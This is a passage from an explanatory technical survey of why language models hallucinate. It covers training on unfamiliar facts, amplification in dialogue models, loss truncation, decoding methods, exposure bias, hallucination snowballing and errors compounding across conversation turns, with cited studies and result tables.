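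The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Its accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the training examples, and removing the Unknown ones improved accuracy, even though it left fewer examples to train on.

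The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. When trained only on Unknown examples, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Training only on MaybeKnown examples hardly affected its accuracy on these questions, which was 98.4% at the early stopping point and 97.5% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a regression:

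$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. In the experiment with this mix, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. The pattern also held, less strongly, for seven kinds of question not in the training data.

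### What the model learns from unfamiliar facts

Every training answer is a definite name or place, whether or not the model already knew it. The proposed mechanism is that the model therefore learns to assert things it can't recall. A dialogue model may learn to do the same when it imitates facts that crowdworkers added from memory.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to Unknown questions in the half-and-half dataset with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Continuing training to 50 passes no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

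This intervention is useful, but it doesn't prove the mechanism. Learning new facts might instead overwrite old ones, and replacing the answers with "I don't know" would prevent that too. Katie Kang and others provided better evidence for a learned habit in 2024. When they gave their fine-tuned models unfamiliar questions, the responses resembled those paired with unfamiliar questions in training. Becker and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since their models declined far less often when trained on unknown claims.

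Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short answers. But they report that Meta took this line of research into account when fine-tuning Llama 3, by keeping the examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Later tests with invented people

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gained more control by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, extra pretraining on 2,000 of these people and left out the other 1,000. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of the 3,000 and tested it on others it had learned about in pretraining. They repeated the main experiments with three other models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

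When all the fine-tuning examples of one type, such as universities, were about unknown people, accuracy on that type fell by more than half, and accuracy on real-world questions also fell. A few unknown examples did much more harm when the training data had no known examples of the same type. The overall share of unknown facts is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

These results point in the same direction as the 2024 study, but the harm appeared sooner. Dang and colleagues normally used only three passes through the data, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found little harm after five to ten. The smaller model may be part of the reason, and facts from a brief round of extra pretraining may be easier to disrupt than those from ordinary pretraining. Whatever the reason, stopping training early may not always prevent the harm.

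Dang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside the model by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Training on unknown facts reduced attention to the person's name, and accuracy tended to fall with it. A model that attends less to the name may produce a university that would be plausible for anyone.

To test whether this was a cause, Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers. Accuracy recovered substantially on the affected type of question and on real-world questions, but on the real-world questions attention to names fell further. They point out that the penalty also blocks the increase in attention to names that training on known facts normally produces. So changes in the attention layers contribute to the errors, but attention to names can't fully explain them.

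The order of training examples also matters. When known examples made up 20% of the data and came at the end, the model answered questions about the invented people about as accurately as one trained only on known facts. The same examples worked less well when shuffled. Similarly, in FaithDial, a final round of training on faithful replies undid the effect of earlier training on unfaithful ones.

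The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts in one reasoning task at a time, then measured how far accuracy fell on that task and on rewritten versions of it. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.6% on the original task, 16.6% on versions with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7% on versions with the same meaning in different words. Testing the model with reworded questions about the new material could therefore miss much of the damage.

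## The view that likelihood training and decoding add errors of their own

In the 2022 audit, most of the models produced unsupported replies more often than the crowdworkers they were trained to imitate. This increase, known as amplification, suggests that the models, or the way developers train and run them, add errors beyond those copied from the training data.

### Amplification in three models

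Dziri and colleagues compared the crowdworkers' replies with those of three models. The simplest was GPT-2, which receives the snippet and the last few messages as one text and continues it.

*Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation* (Prabhumoye, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) describes DoHA, a model built from BART. BART is a pretrained model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Each layer of BART's decoder has one attention step that covers the conversation and the document together, while DoHA has a separate step for each. This change brought the model's wording closer to that of the human replies, but most of those replies were unsupported, so the improvement doesn't show that DoHA is more faithful.

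CTRL is GPT-2 with control codes, a method from Rashkin and colleagues. Each training example carries three labels, which a program works out from the human reply:

- whether the reply uses first-person words such as "I"
- whether a high, medium or low share of its words appear in the snippet
- whether an entailment classifier predicts that the snippet supports it

When the model generates replies, the developers always set the labels to "no first person", "high overlap" and "supported". The model therefore trains on every reply but is steered towards imitating only those with these labels. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 44% of the training replies used the first person, and the classifier labelled only 23% as supported.

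The table shows the percentage of replies that the audit's two linguistics students labelled wholly or partly unsupported, and then the percentage they labelled uncooperative (supported by the snippet but unsuited to the conversation).

| Replies from | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 62.0% / 8.5% | 66.5% / 4.1% | 63.9% / 0.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% / 3.6% | 81.5% / 5.5% | 79.0% / 5.0% |
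| DoHA | 68.5% / 7.1% | 72.5% / 5.0% | 78.0% / 5.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% / 42.0% | 67.0% / 17.0% | 65.2% / 20.7% |

With 200 replies per cell, the difference between two rates has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. GPT-2 clearly amplified hallucination on all three datasets. DoHA clearly did so only on TopicalChat, and its smaller increases on the other two could be due to chance. CTRL's rate was far below the human rate on Wizard of Wikipedia and about the same as the human rate on the other two datasets.

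The audit's text calls GPT-2's 19.2-point rise on Wizard of Wikipedia a rise in "full" hallucination, but its table shows that the overall rate rose by that amount. Wholly unsupported replies increased much more, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partly unsupported ones fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. The crowdworkers usually mixed their own material with the snippet, whereas GPT-2 usually ignored the snippet.

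In one conversation, one speaker asks what the other thinks about cinematography, and the snippet defines the term. In GPT-2's reply, the speaker claims to be studying the subject and to have over 15 years of experience. In DoHA's reply, the speaker claims to enjoy the science and art of motion-picture photography. CTRL's reply opens with "You're right", although nobody had made a claim, and then repeats nearly the whole definition.

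CTRL's reply shows how control codes can make a model faithful but uncooperative. In the FaithDial study, Dziri and colleagues found the same problem with T5. Control codes lowered the average cooperativeness of T5's faithful replies from 2.97 to 1.97 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Still, CTRL is useful for understanding amplification because it has the same underlying network as GPT-2, and the auditors trained both on the same conversations with the same kind of loss and used the same decoding setting. Adding labels was enough to lower the rate on Wizard of Wikipedia by 45 points. Amplification is therefore avoidable with likelihood training, at least when the model has a signal that separates supported replies from the rest.

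The auditors suggested that amplification could come from exposure bias (a model's overreliance on its own earlier words), the sensitivity of likelihood training to noisy replies, the randomness of decoding, and habits from pretraining. These were conjectures, as the auditors did not vary the loss or the decoding method and left the role of each factor to future work. The evidence on likelihood training and decoding comes from other studies.

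### Why noisy replies have so much influence

Likelihood training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each training reply. The penalty is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01 and 13.8 for one in a million, and it is infinite for zero. A few replies with tiny probabilities could outweigh good predictions on many others, so training discourages the model from giving a tiny probability to any reply in its data, even a mistaken one.

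Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, illustrate how likelihood training can cause errors by fitting a single bell curve to two separate clusters of numbers. One cluster, around zero, represents valid outputs, and the other represents noise. The curve with the highest likelihood peaks between the two clusters, so its most probable output is one that rarely occurs in the data.

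Noisy training data alone explains why a model repeats made-up claims, but not why its replies contain more of them than the data. A model that can't match its data may fit it in a way that produces worse replies than those it was trained on, as a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters can give high probability to the empty space between them. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which can represent many separate kinds of reply.

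Kang and Hashimoto also looked for noise in Gigaword, a collection of news texts paired with headlines. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One headline about a Microsoft product launch gave the day as Thursday, which the text did not mention. A model can learn to give "Thursday" a high probability here only by becoming more likely to add unsupported days to other headlines.

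Such headlines were harder to predict, with an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained new facts. This suggests that loss could be used to find noise without human labels.

### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, ignores the training examples that the model predicts worst:

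1. Train the model on all the data for a while. Early losses say little about which examples are noisy, and even a headline with an invented fact can teach the model to write fluently.
2. Keep a record of recent losses and use it to estimate the cut-off above which a fraction $c$ of the examples fall.
3. Continue training, but skip any example whose loss is above the cut-off.

They justify this with a bound on total variation, a measure of how easily one could tell the model's text from the reference text. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Unlike the logarithmic loss, it can't become infinite because of one bad example. Their result is

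$$\text{TV}(\hat{p}, p_{\text{ref}})^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat{p}) + 2c + c^2$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the training text and $p_t$ is what remains of it after truncation. The KL term is the loss on the remaining text, minus a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose a model reproduces 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% a probability of zero. Its ordinary loss is infinite, although the total variation is only 0.1. If $c$ is 0.1, the KL term is zero and the bound is $\sqrt{0.21}$, or about 0.46. This bound is loose, but it reflects the model's quality better than the infinite loss does.

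In their main experiment, however, Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6. The last two terms then add up to 1.56, but total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The case for truncation at that setting depends on the experimental results.

Kang and Hashimoto's results for truncation are encouraging. When they drew headlines directly from each model's probabilities, truncation raised a quality score based on human ratings from 0.58 to 0.70, while a diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Crowdworkers also rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from the truncated model averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for the best alternative. But for this test, the truncated model also used a stricter selection method, which generates many headlines and picks from the most probable tenth. Neither truncation nor selection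 was tested alone, so the ratings don't show how much each contributed.

The FaithDial study is a cleaner test for dialogue. Truncation lowered T5's hallucination rate by about a quarter when the model was trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia, but made no real difference when it was trained on FaithDial's corrected conversations, as one would expect if truncation works by discarding noise. Even on the original data, truncation achieved less than half the improvement that correcting the data did. One likely reason is that truncation removes only what the model predicts badly. Most replies in Wizard of Wikipedia are unsupported, and remarks like "I love to surf" are so common that a model may predict them quite well.

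### How decoding rules choose a token

Even a well-trained model gives some probability to wrong words, and the decoding method determines how often they appear. Suppose a model has the snippet saying that the invented lighthouse opened in 1874, and has written "The lighthouse opened in". The table shows the rounded percentage chance that each method chooses each year, treating a year as a single token.

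| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus 0.6 | Nucleus 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 (right) | 50% | 100% | 77% | 34% | 71% | 53% |
| the (as in "the 1870s") | 20% | 0 | 12% | 21% | 29% | 21% |
| 1847 (wrong) | 15% | 0 | 7% | 19% | 0 | 16% |
| 1878 (wrong) | 10% | 0 | 3% | 15% | 0 | 11% |
| June (not in the snippet) | 5% | 0 | 1% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

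Greedy decoding always takes the top token. Temperature sampling keeps every token but changes the odds. It raises each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives the most likely tokens a larger share, while a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which gives unlikely ones a larger share. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 changes nothing, temperatures close to 0 approach greedy decoding, and very high temperatures make all tokens almost equally likely.

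Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6 keeps only "1874" and "the", because their combined probability reaches the threshold, so it excludes both wrong years. With a threshold of 0.9, it excludes only "June" and picks a wrong year 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% under the unmodified probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. Keeping the top two would have the same effect here as nucleus sampling at 0.6, but keeping the top 20 would exclude nothing.

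The cautious methods do well in this example because the right year has the highest probability. If the model gave 50% to 1847 and only 15% to the correct year, 1874, greedy decoding would be wrong every time, while sampling at a temperature of 2 would produce the right year 19% of the time. The auditors conjectured that a model with the relevant facts in its input often gives the correct reply the highest probability. If so, random sampling can only make its replies less faithful.

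Cautious decoding could also cause amplification. Suppose "I" has a 62% probability of being the first token of a reply and always leads to a personal remark. Nucleus sampling at 0.6, the setting in the audit, would then allow only "I" as the first token, and every reply would be personal. Real distributions are rarely so simple, but any method that favours the most probable tokens can turn a pattern found in most replies into one found in all of them. On this account, greedy decoding should produce more hallucinations, which is the opposite of what the auditors expected.

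### Changing only the decoding method

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Neural Path Hunter*, supports the auditors' expectation. One GPT-2 model generated 300 replies with each of five decoding methods, and human judges looked for claims that the supplied facts did not support. One method, beam search, develops several partial replies at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability.

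| Decoding method | Hallucinated replies |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3% |
| Beam search | 25.7% |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.9 | 31.7% |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.5 | 33.0% |
| Top-k sampling with 20 tokens | 40.3% |

Because the model was the same throughout, this is good evidence that decoding affects faithfulness. Randomness alone does not explain the effect, however. Nucleus sampling at 0.5 did no better than at 0.9, although it excludes far more tokens, and about a fifth of the replies were hallucinated even with no randomness.

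The same study provides a counterexample to amplification. In its training data, 54.8% of the human replies named people, films or other things that appeared in neither the conversation nor the nearest supplied facts. This share is higher than the model's hallucination rate with any decoding method. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but it suggests that amplification depends on the dataset.

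Discarding some of a trained model's replies can also make its output more faithful. Rashkin and colleagues had GPT-2 generate up to ten replies and stop at the first that avoided the first person, stayed close to the snippet's wording and passed the entailment classifier. This raised the share of replies that the classifier judged supported from 34% to 71% without retraining. The same classifier helped choose the replies and then scored them, so the true improvement was probably smaller. Even so, the model could evidently write many supported replies that were not produced when only one was sampled.

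### Factual-nucleus sampling

Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had a model with 530 billion weights continue a sentence about lung cancer. With greedy decoding, it gave an estimate of the number of diagnoses and then repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit.

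Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. For example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false, but the model's ending, "a Lutheran minister", made it so. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as each sentence proceeds:

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $p$ is the starting threshold, $\lambda$ is the rate of decay and $\omega$ is a floor. The threshold resets to $p$ at the start of each sentence.

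With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. The year is the fifth token in the lighthouse sentence, so the 0.59 threshold allows only "1874" and "the". Ordinary nucleus sampling at 0.9 would also allow the two wrong years.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues had models continue thousands of prompts and measured the share of names, dates and similar items in the output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. These are the results for true prompts and a model with 1.3 billion weights. Diversity is based on the number of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations, and samples of Wikipedia text score 0.77.

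| Decoding method | Unsupported names and dates | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |

Factual-nucleus sampling with the lower floor came close to greedy decoding's error rate with much less repetition, but it lost over a third of nucleus sampling's diversity. Lowering the threshold of ordinary nucleus sampling also reduced errors, but factual-nucleus sampling made fewer at the same level of diversity. Greedy decoding may look more accurate in this test than it is, because a text that repeats one correct sentence has fewer chances for error.

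Error rates fell as models grew, but the gap between greedy decoding and nucleus sampling stayed at about 12.5 percentage points for models with 1.3 billion, 8.3 billion and 530 billion weights. Greedy decoding also did not remove errors that came from wrong associations in the model. For example, the largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes books similar to those of the real author, Nicholas Sparks.

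Changes in training helped more than the new decoding method. Extra training on Wikipedia alone made almost no difference to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. When Lee and colleagues put the article's title in front of every sentence, so that "he" or "it" had a clear referent, the error rate with nucleus sampling fell from 52.4% to 34.4%. It fell to 31.6% when they also ignored the loss on the first half of each sentence, which concentrated training on the second half, where most facts appear. Both changes kept the likelihood loss, so the error rate seems to depend heavily on which tokens the loss covers and what context the model has for them.

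### Decoding in recent models

Some newer decoding methods use the source document directly. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one, context-aware decoding, which compares the model's probabilities with and without the document and boosts the tokens that the document makes more likely. If the lighthouse model would give 1874 and 1847 a 5% chance each without the snippet, then the snippet makes 1874 ten times as likely and 1847 only three times as likely, so context-aware decoding would widen the gap.

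The choice among ordinary decoding methods still affects how well summaries match their sources. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compares these methods using AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a text. On summaries of BBC articles, the older model BART scored 61.9 with beam search, 58.9 with greedy decoding and 19.2 with random sampling. A newer LLaMA model scored 86.1, 83.6 and 67.3, so random sampling lowered its score much less than BART's, but still by almost 19 points compared with beam search.

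Temperature made almost no difference to hallucination rates in HalluHard, the test of long answers with citations. Fan and colleagues measured average rates of 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5% for GLM-4.7 at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1, and rates of 60.0% and 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at temperatures of 0 and 1. They could not run the same test on OpenAI's GPT models because users can't set their temperature.

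One explanation is that these models often give wrong answers the highest probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines confident errors by Mistral and Qwen models, using ten new samples for each error. At a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral's samples and 72.3% of Qwen's repeated the same wrong name or other item, and fewer than 7.1% contained the right one. At a temperature of 1, the models repeated the error less often but became incoherent rather than correct. Because the study selected confident errors, it can't show how common they are. Where they occur, lowering the temperature makes the models repeat the mistake more consistently instead of correcting it.

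Sampling can also replace one wrong answer with another. If a model has not learned an obscure paper's findings, it may spread probability over dozens of plausible claims, nearly all of them false. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at a higher temperature then changes which claim the model makes but hardly changes the hallucination rate.

Lamba and colleagues list greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures among the possible causes of hallucination, because these methods reinforce associations from training and can commit a model to an early mistake. This is plausible when the most likely token is wrong. But in the studies of dialogue and summaries where the model was given a source, greedy decoding and beam search consistently produced more faithful text than random sampling.

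The difference in results may therefore depend less on the models' age than on whether their input contains the answer. Some evidence contradicts this explanation. Lee and colleagues' models had no source document and still made fewer errors with greedy decoding. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) likewise found that Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. HalluHard's temperature test can't resolve the question because Fan and colleagues ran it without web search, so the models had no retrieved pages to be faithful to.

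## How a model's own earlier words lead it into further errors

Once a decoding method has chosen a token, that token becomes part of the input for every later token. An early mistake can therefore lead to others in the same reply. It can also affect later turns, because a chatbot normally receives its own previous replies along with each new message.

### Exposure bias

In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of a human-written reply from the human's preceding tokens, even where the model would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model is in use, the preceding tokens ($y_{<t}$ in the formula for a reply's probability) are its own. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

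Suppose a model given the lighthouse snippet writes that the lighthouse opened in 1847 instead of 1874. It must then continue from a mistake, which it rarely had to do in training. It may also have learned to rely too heavily on the preceding words, because in training they always came from the reply it was supposed to produce.

The 2022 auditors suggested exposure bias as a cause of amplification but did not test it. There is some evidence from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on medical texts and tested them on medical texts and four unfamiliar kinds of text: IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Some models had only ordinary likelihood training. Others also had Minimum Risk Training, in which the model generates several translations of each sentence and training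 lowers the expected penalty:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here $\Delta$ increases as a generated translation $\tilde{y}$ becomes less similar to the human translation $y$. The model writes whole translations during this training, so a poor start that leads to a poor ending raises the penalty.

Two German speakers looked for translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. With likelihood training alone, these made up 1–2% of the translations of medical texts but 33% of the other translations. Minimum Risk Training reduced the 33% to 26%, and in a second set-up from 35% to 29%.

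One sentence from the Koran tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The likelihood-trained model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines". The first two words are right, but the rest reads like a medicine leaflet. After Minimum Risk Training, the model wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", which is still a bad translation, but "dleugner" is at least based on the German word for "denier".

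Wang and Sennrich also measured the probabilities that the models gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the likelihood-trained model gave clearly higher probability to the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave both sentences' tokens about the same probability, so a translation that started badly was unlikely to be penalized later. Minimum Risk Training widened the gap between the correct translations and the random sentences.

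This is good evidence that the training objective affects hallucination, but weaker evidence that exposure bias does, because Minimum Risk Training also rewards whole translations for resembling the human one, which may reduce hallucination for reasons unrelated to exposure bias. Most of the hallucinations remained, and moving to unfamiliar texts had a far larger effect than changing the objective. Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is partly to blame and that its importance varies between datasets.

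### Justifying a wrong first answer

A model can also produce a false claim to support a mistake it has just made, even if it rejects the same claim in another conversation. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this hallucination snowballing. In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

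Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether a US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of 12 flights included a route between two cities. All the numbers were prime, no such senators existed and no route connected the cities, so a model's wrong answer would normally come with a false claim, such as a flight that was not on the list. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about that claim in a new conversation.

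| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers whose supporting claim the model later rejected | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |
| Prime numbers | ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| Prime numbers | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6% | 68.6% | 0% |
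| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |

(The 68.6% is the paper's figure, but its counts, 98 of 153, give 64.1%.) On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims, except ChatGPT's about prime numbers.

The rejection rates may somewhat overstate how often the models recognised their mistakes. A prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself, so "no" was always the right answer when the models were asked about a proposed factor. A model that tended to say "no" could have given that answer without recognising its mistake.

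Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that the questions need several steps of computation, which a model can't complete before its first token, and that the model then writes an explanation consistent with its guess. Asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced errors. This fits their account, but the reasoning also gave the models more computation before they answered, so the result doesn't show how much of the error came from committing to an answer early.

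A model can still reach the right answer after an error in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took reasoning that had led to correct answers, altered one step and had the model continue from there. According to a model judge, the error led to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases. The model explicitly corrected the error in 26.9% and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45.3%. A simpler rule-based count put the share of wrong answers at 43.0%, so the figures depend on the method.

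### Changing one word of an earlier answer

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Each test conversation had two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong set the model's first answer to "yes" or "no" and measured how the probabilities for the second answer changed. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that one token, so nothing else could have caused the change.

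Armstrong tested 22 open models on 3,600 pairs of questions and traced the effect to a single direction in each model's internal activity, a pattern shared across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of the effect in place.

This effect is not necessarily an error, because the questions were mostly matters of judgement. A sensible person's view on whether chess is a sport might well affect their view on whether it is a hobby. But the same influence could do harm when the first answer is wrong.

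### Hallucination in later turns

HalluHard, which tests long answers with citations, measures hallucination over three turns. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in later turns in law, research and medicine. They attribute this to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, they also counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later.

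| Model (without web search) | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

For every model, more than three-quarters of the incorrect references did not reappear, so direct repetition can explain only part of the rise. Some repeats might also have happened without the earlier reply, if the model consistently linked a topic to the wrong reference.

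In programming, hallucination rates fell in later turns. According to Fan and colleagues, these conversations often started with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. This is a reasonable explanation, but if the type of question changes from turn to turn, follow-up questions in the other three fields, such as law and medicine, may be harder than the opening ones. HalluHard can't separate this effect from that of the model's earlier replies, because it didn't vary those replies while keeping the later questions the same.

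### Planting errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did vary the earlier replies. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by the 15th turn, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

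Accuracy on individual turns also fell as conversations grew longer. Length alone may have caused this, or the models may have made more errors because their earlier errors were in the context, an effect called self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it by replacing the model's earlier answers with their own and varying how many were wrong. When all of those answers were correct, any fall in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length, so they could attribute any further fall to the errors they added.

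A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if "doubt" is worth −64 and "alone" is worth 46, the total after both is −18. If the history wrongly gives −60 after "doubt", the correct answer on the next turn is −14. A model could therefore get a perfect score even with a history full of errors.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. The largest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect when the history was correct, but even they became less accurate when it contained errors. This may be because models learn from examples in their context, and a long list of wrong totals serves as examples of doing the task badly.

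Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning, so the training of the Qwen3 models probably mattered. It may also have mattered that their reasoning from earlier turns was removed from the history.

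This experiment establishes self-conditioning more firmly than HalluHard does, but for sums rather than factual claims. Sinha and colleagues also looked at published records of models failing at more realistic tasks as agents. Judging from descriptions of what went wrong, they estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning.

### When reasoning does not help

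Reasoning models are less robust when an earlier mistake concerns the same problem they are solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On ten hard competition problems, one incorrect solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5's fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

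In Sinha and colleagues' task, a model could ignore its earlier answers and add up the numbers again. In this experiment, the instructions made the model read the incorrect solution, which may explain why the results differed. The solutions came from a fixed group of models, so most were not the tested model's own words. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy gradually declined.

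Some stronger models also do badly when an earlier mistake is presented as their own. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with mistakes planted either in the assistant's earlier replies or in a suggestion from the user. Performance fell by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on programming problems. Repeating a mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. The tests used only 43 spatial problems and 50 programming problems, and the model had already failed each programming problem once, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

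### How many errors come from earlier replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, attribute more than 70%–90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's earlier responses. They either split problems into parts and gave the model one part per turn, or began with incorrect details and corrected them later. GPT-4o then classified the conversations that ended in a wrong answer by cause. The 70%–90% includes cases where the model carried forward an earlier error and cases where an earlier response seemed right but was misleading. The remaining errors were new mistakes in the last turn.

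This finding depends on how the study selected conversations. It included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the information at once. That makes sense for studying the effect of conversation, but it removes most errors that come from a model's inability to solve the problem. The share among all errors must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower.

The classification also relies on GPT-4o to identify what caused each error, which is difficult to do from a transcript. A final answer may resemble an earlier one because the model copied it or because the model would have made the same mistake anyway. However, Chen and colleagues found that correct and incorrect final answers closely resembled the previous response about equally often, which suggests that models build on their earlier responses whether those are good or bad.

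### What this says about architecture

All the models in these studies are autoregressive, meaning they generate each token from the ones before it. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that such models are "doomed" because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one error ruins the task, its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 37%.

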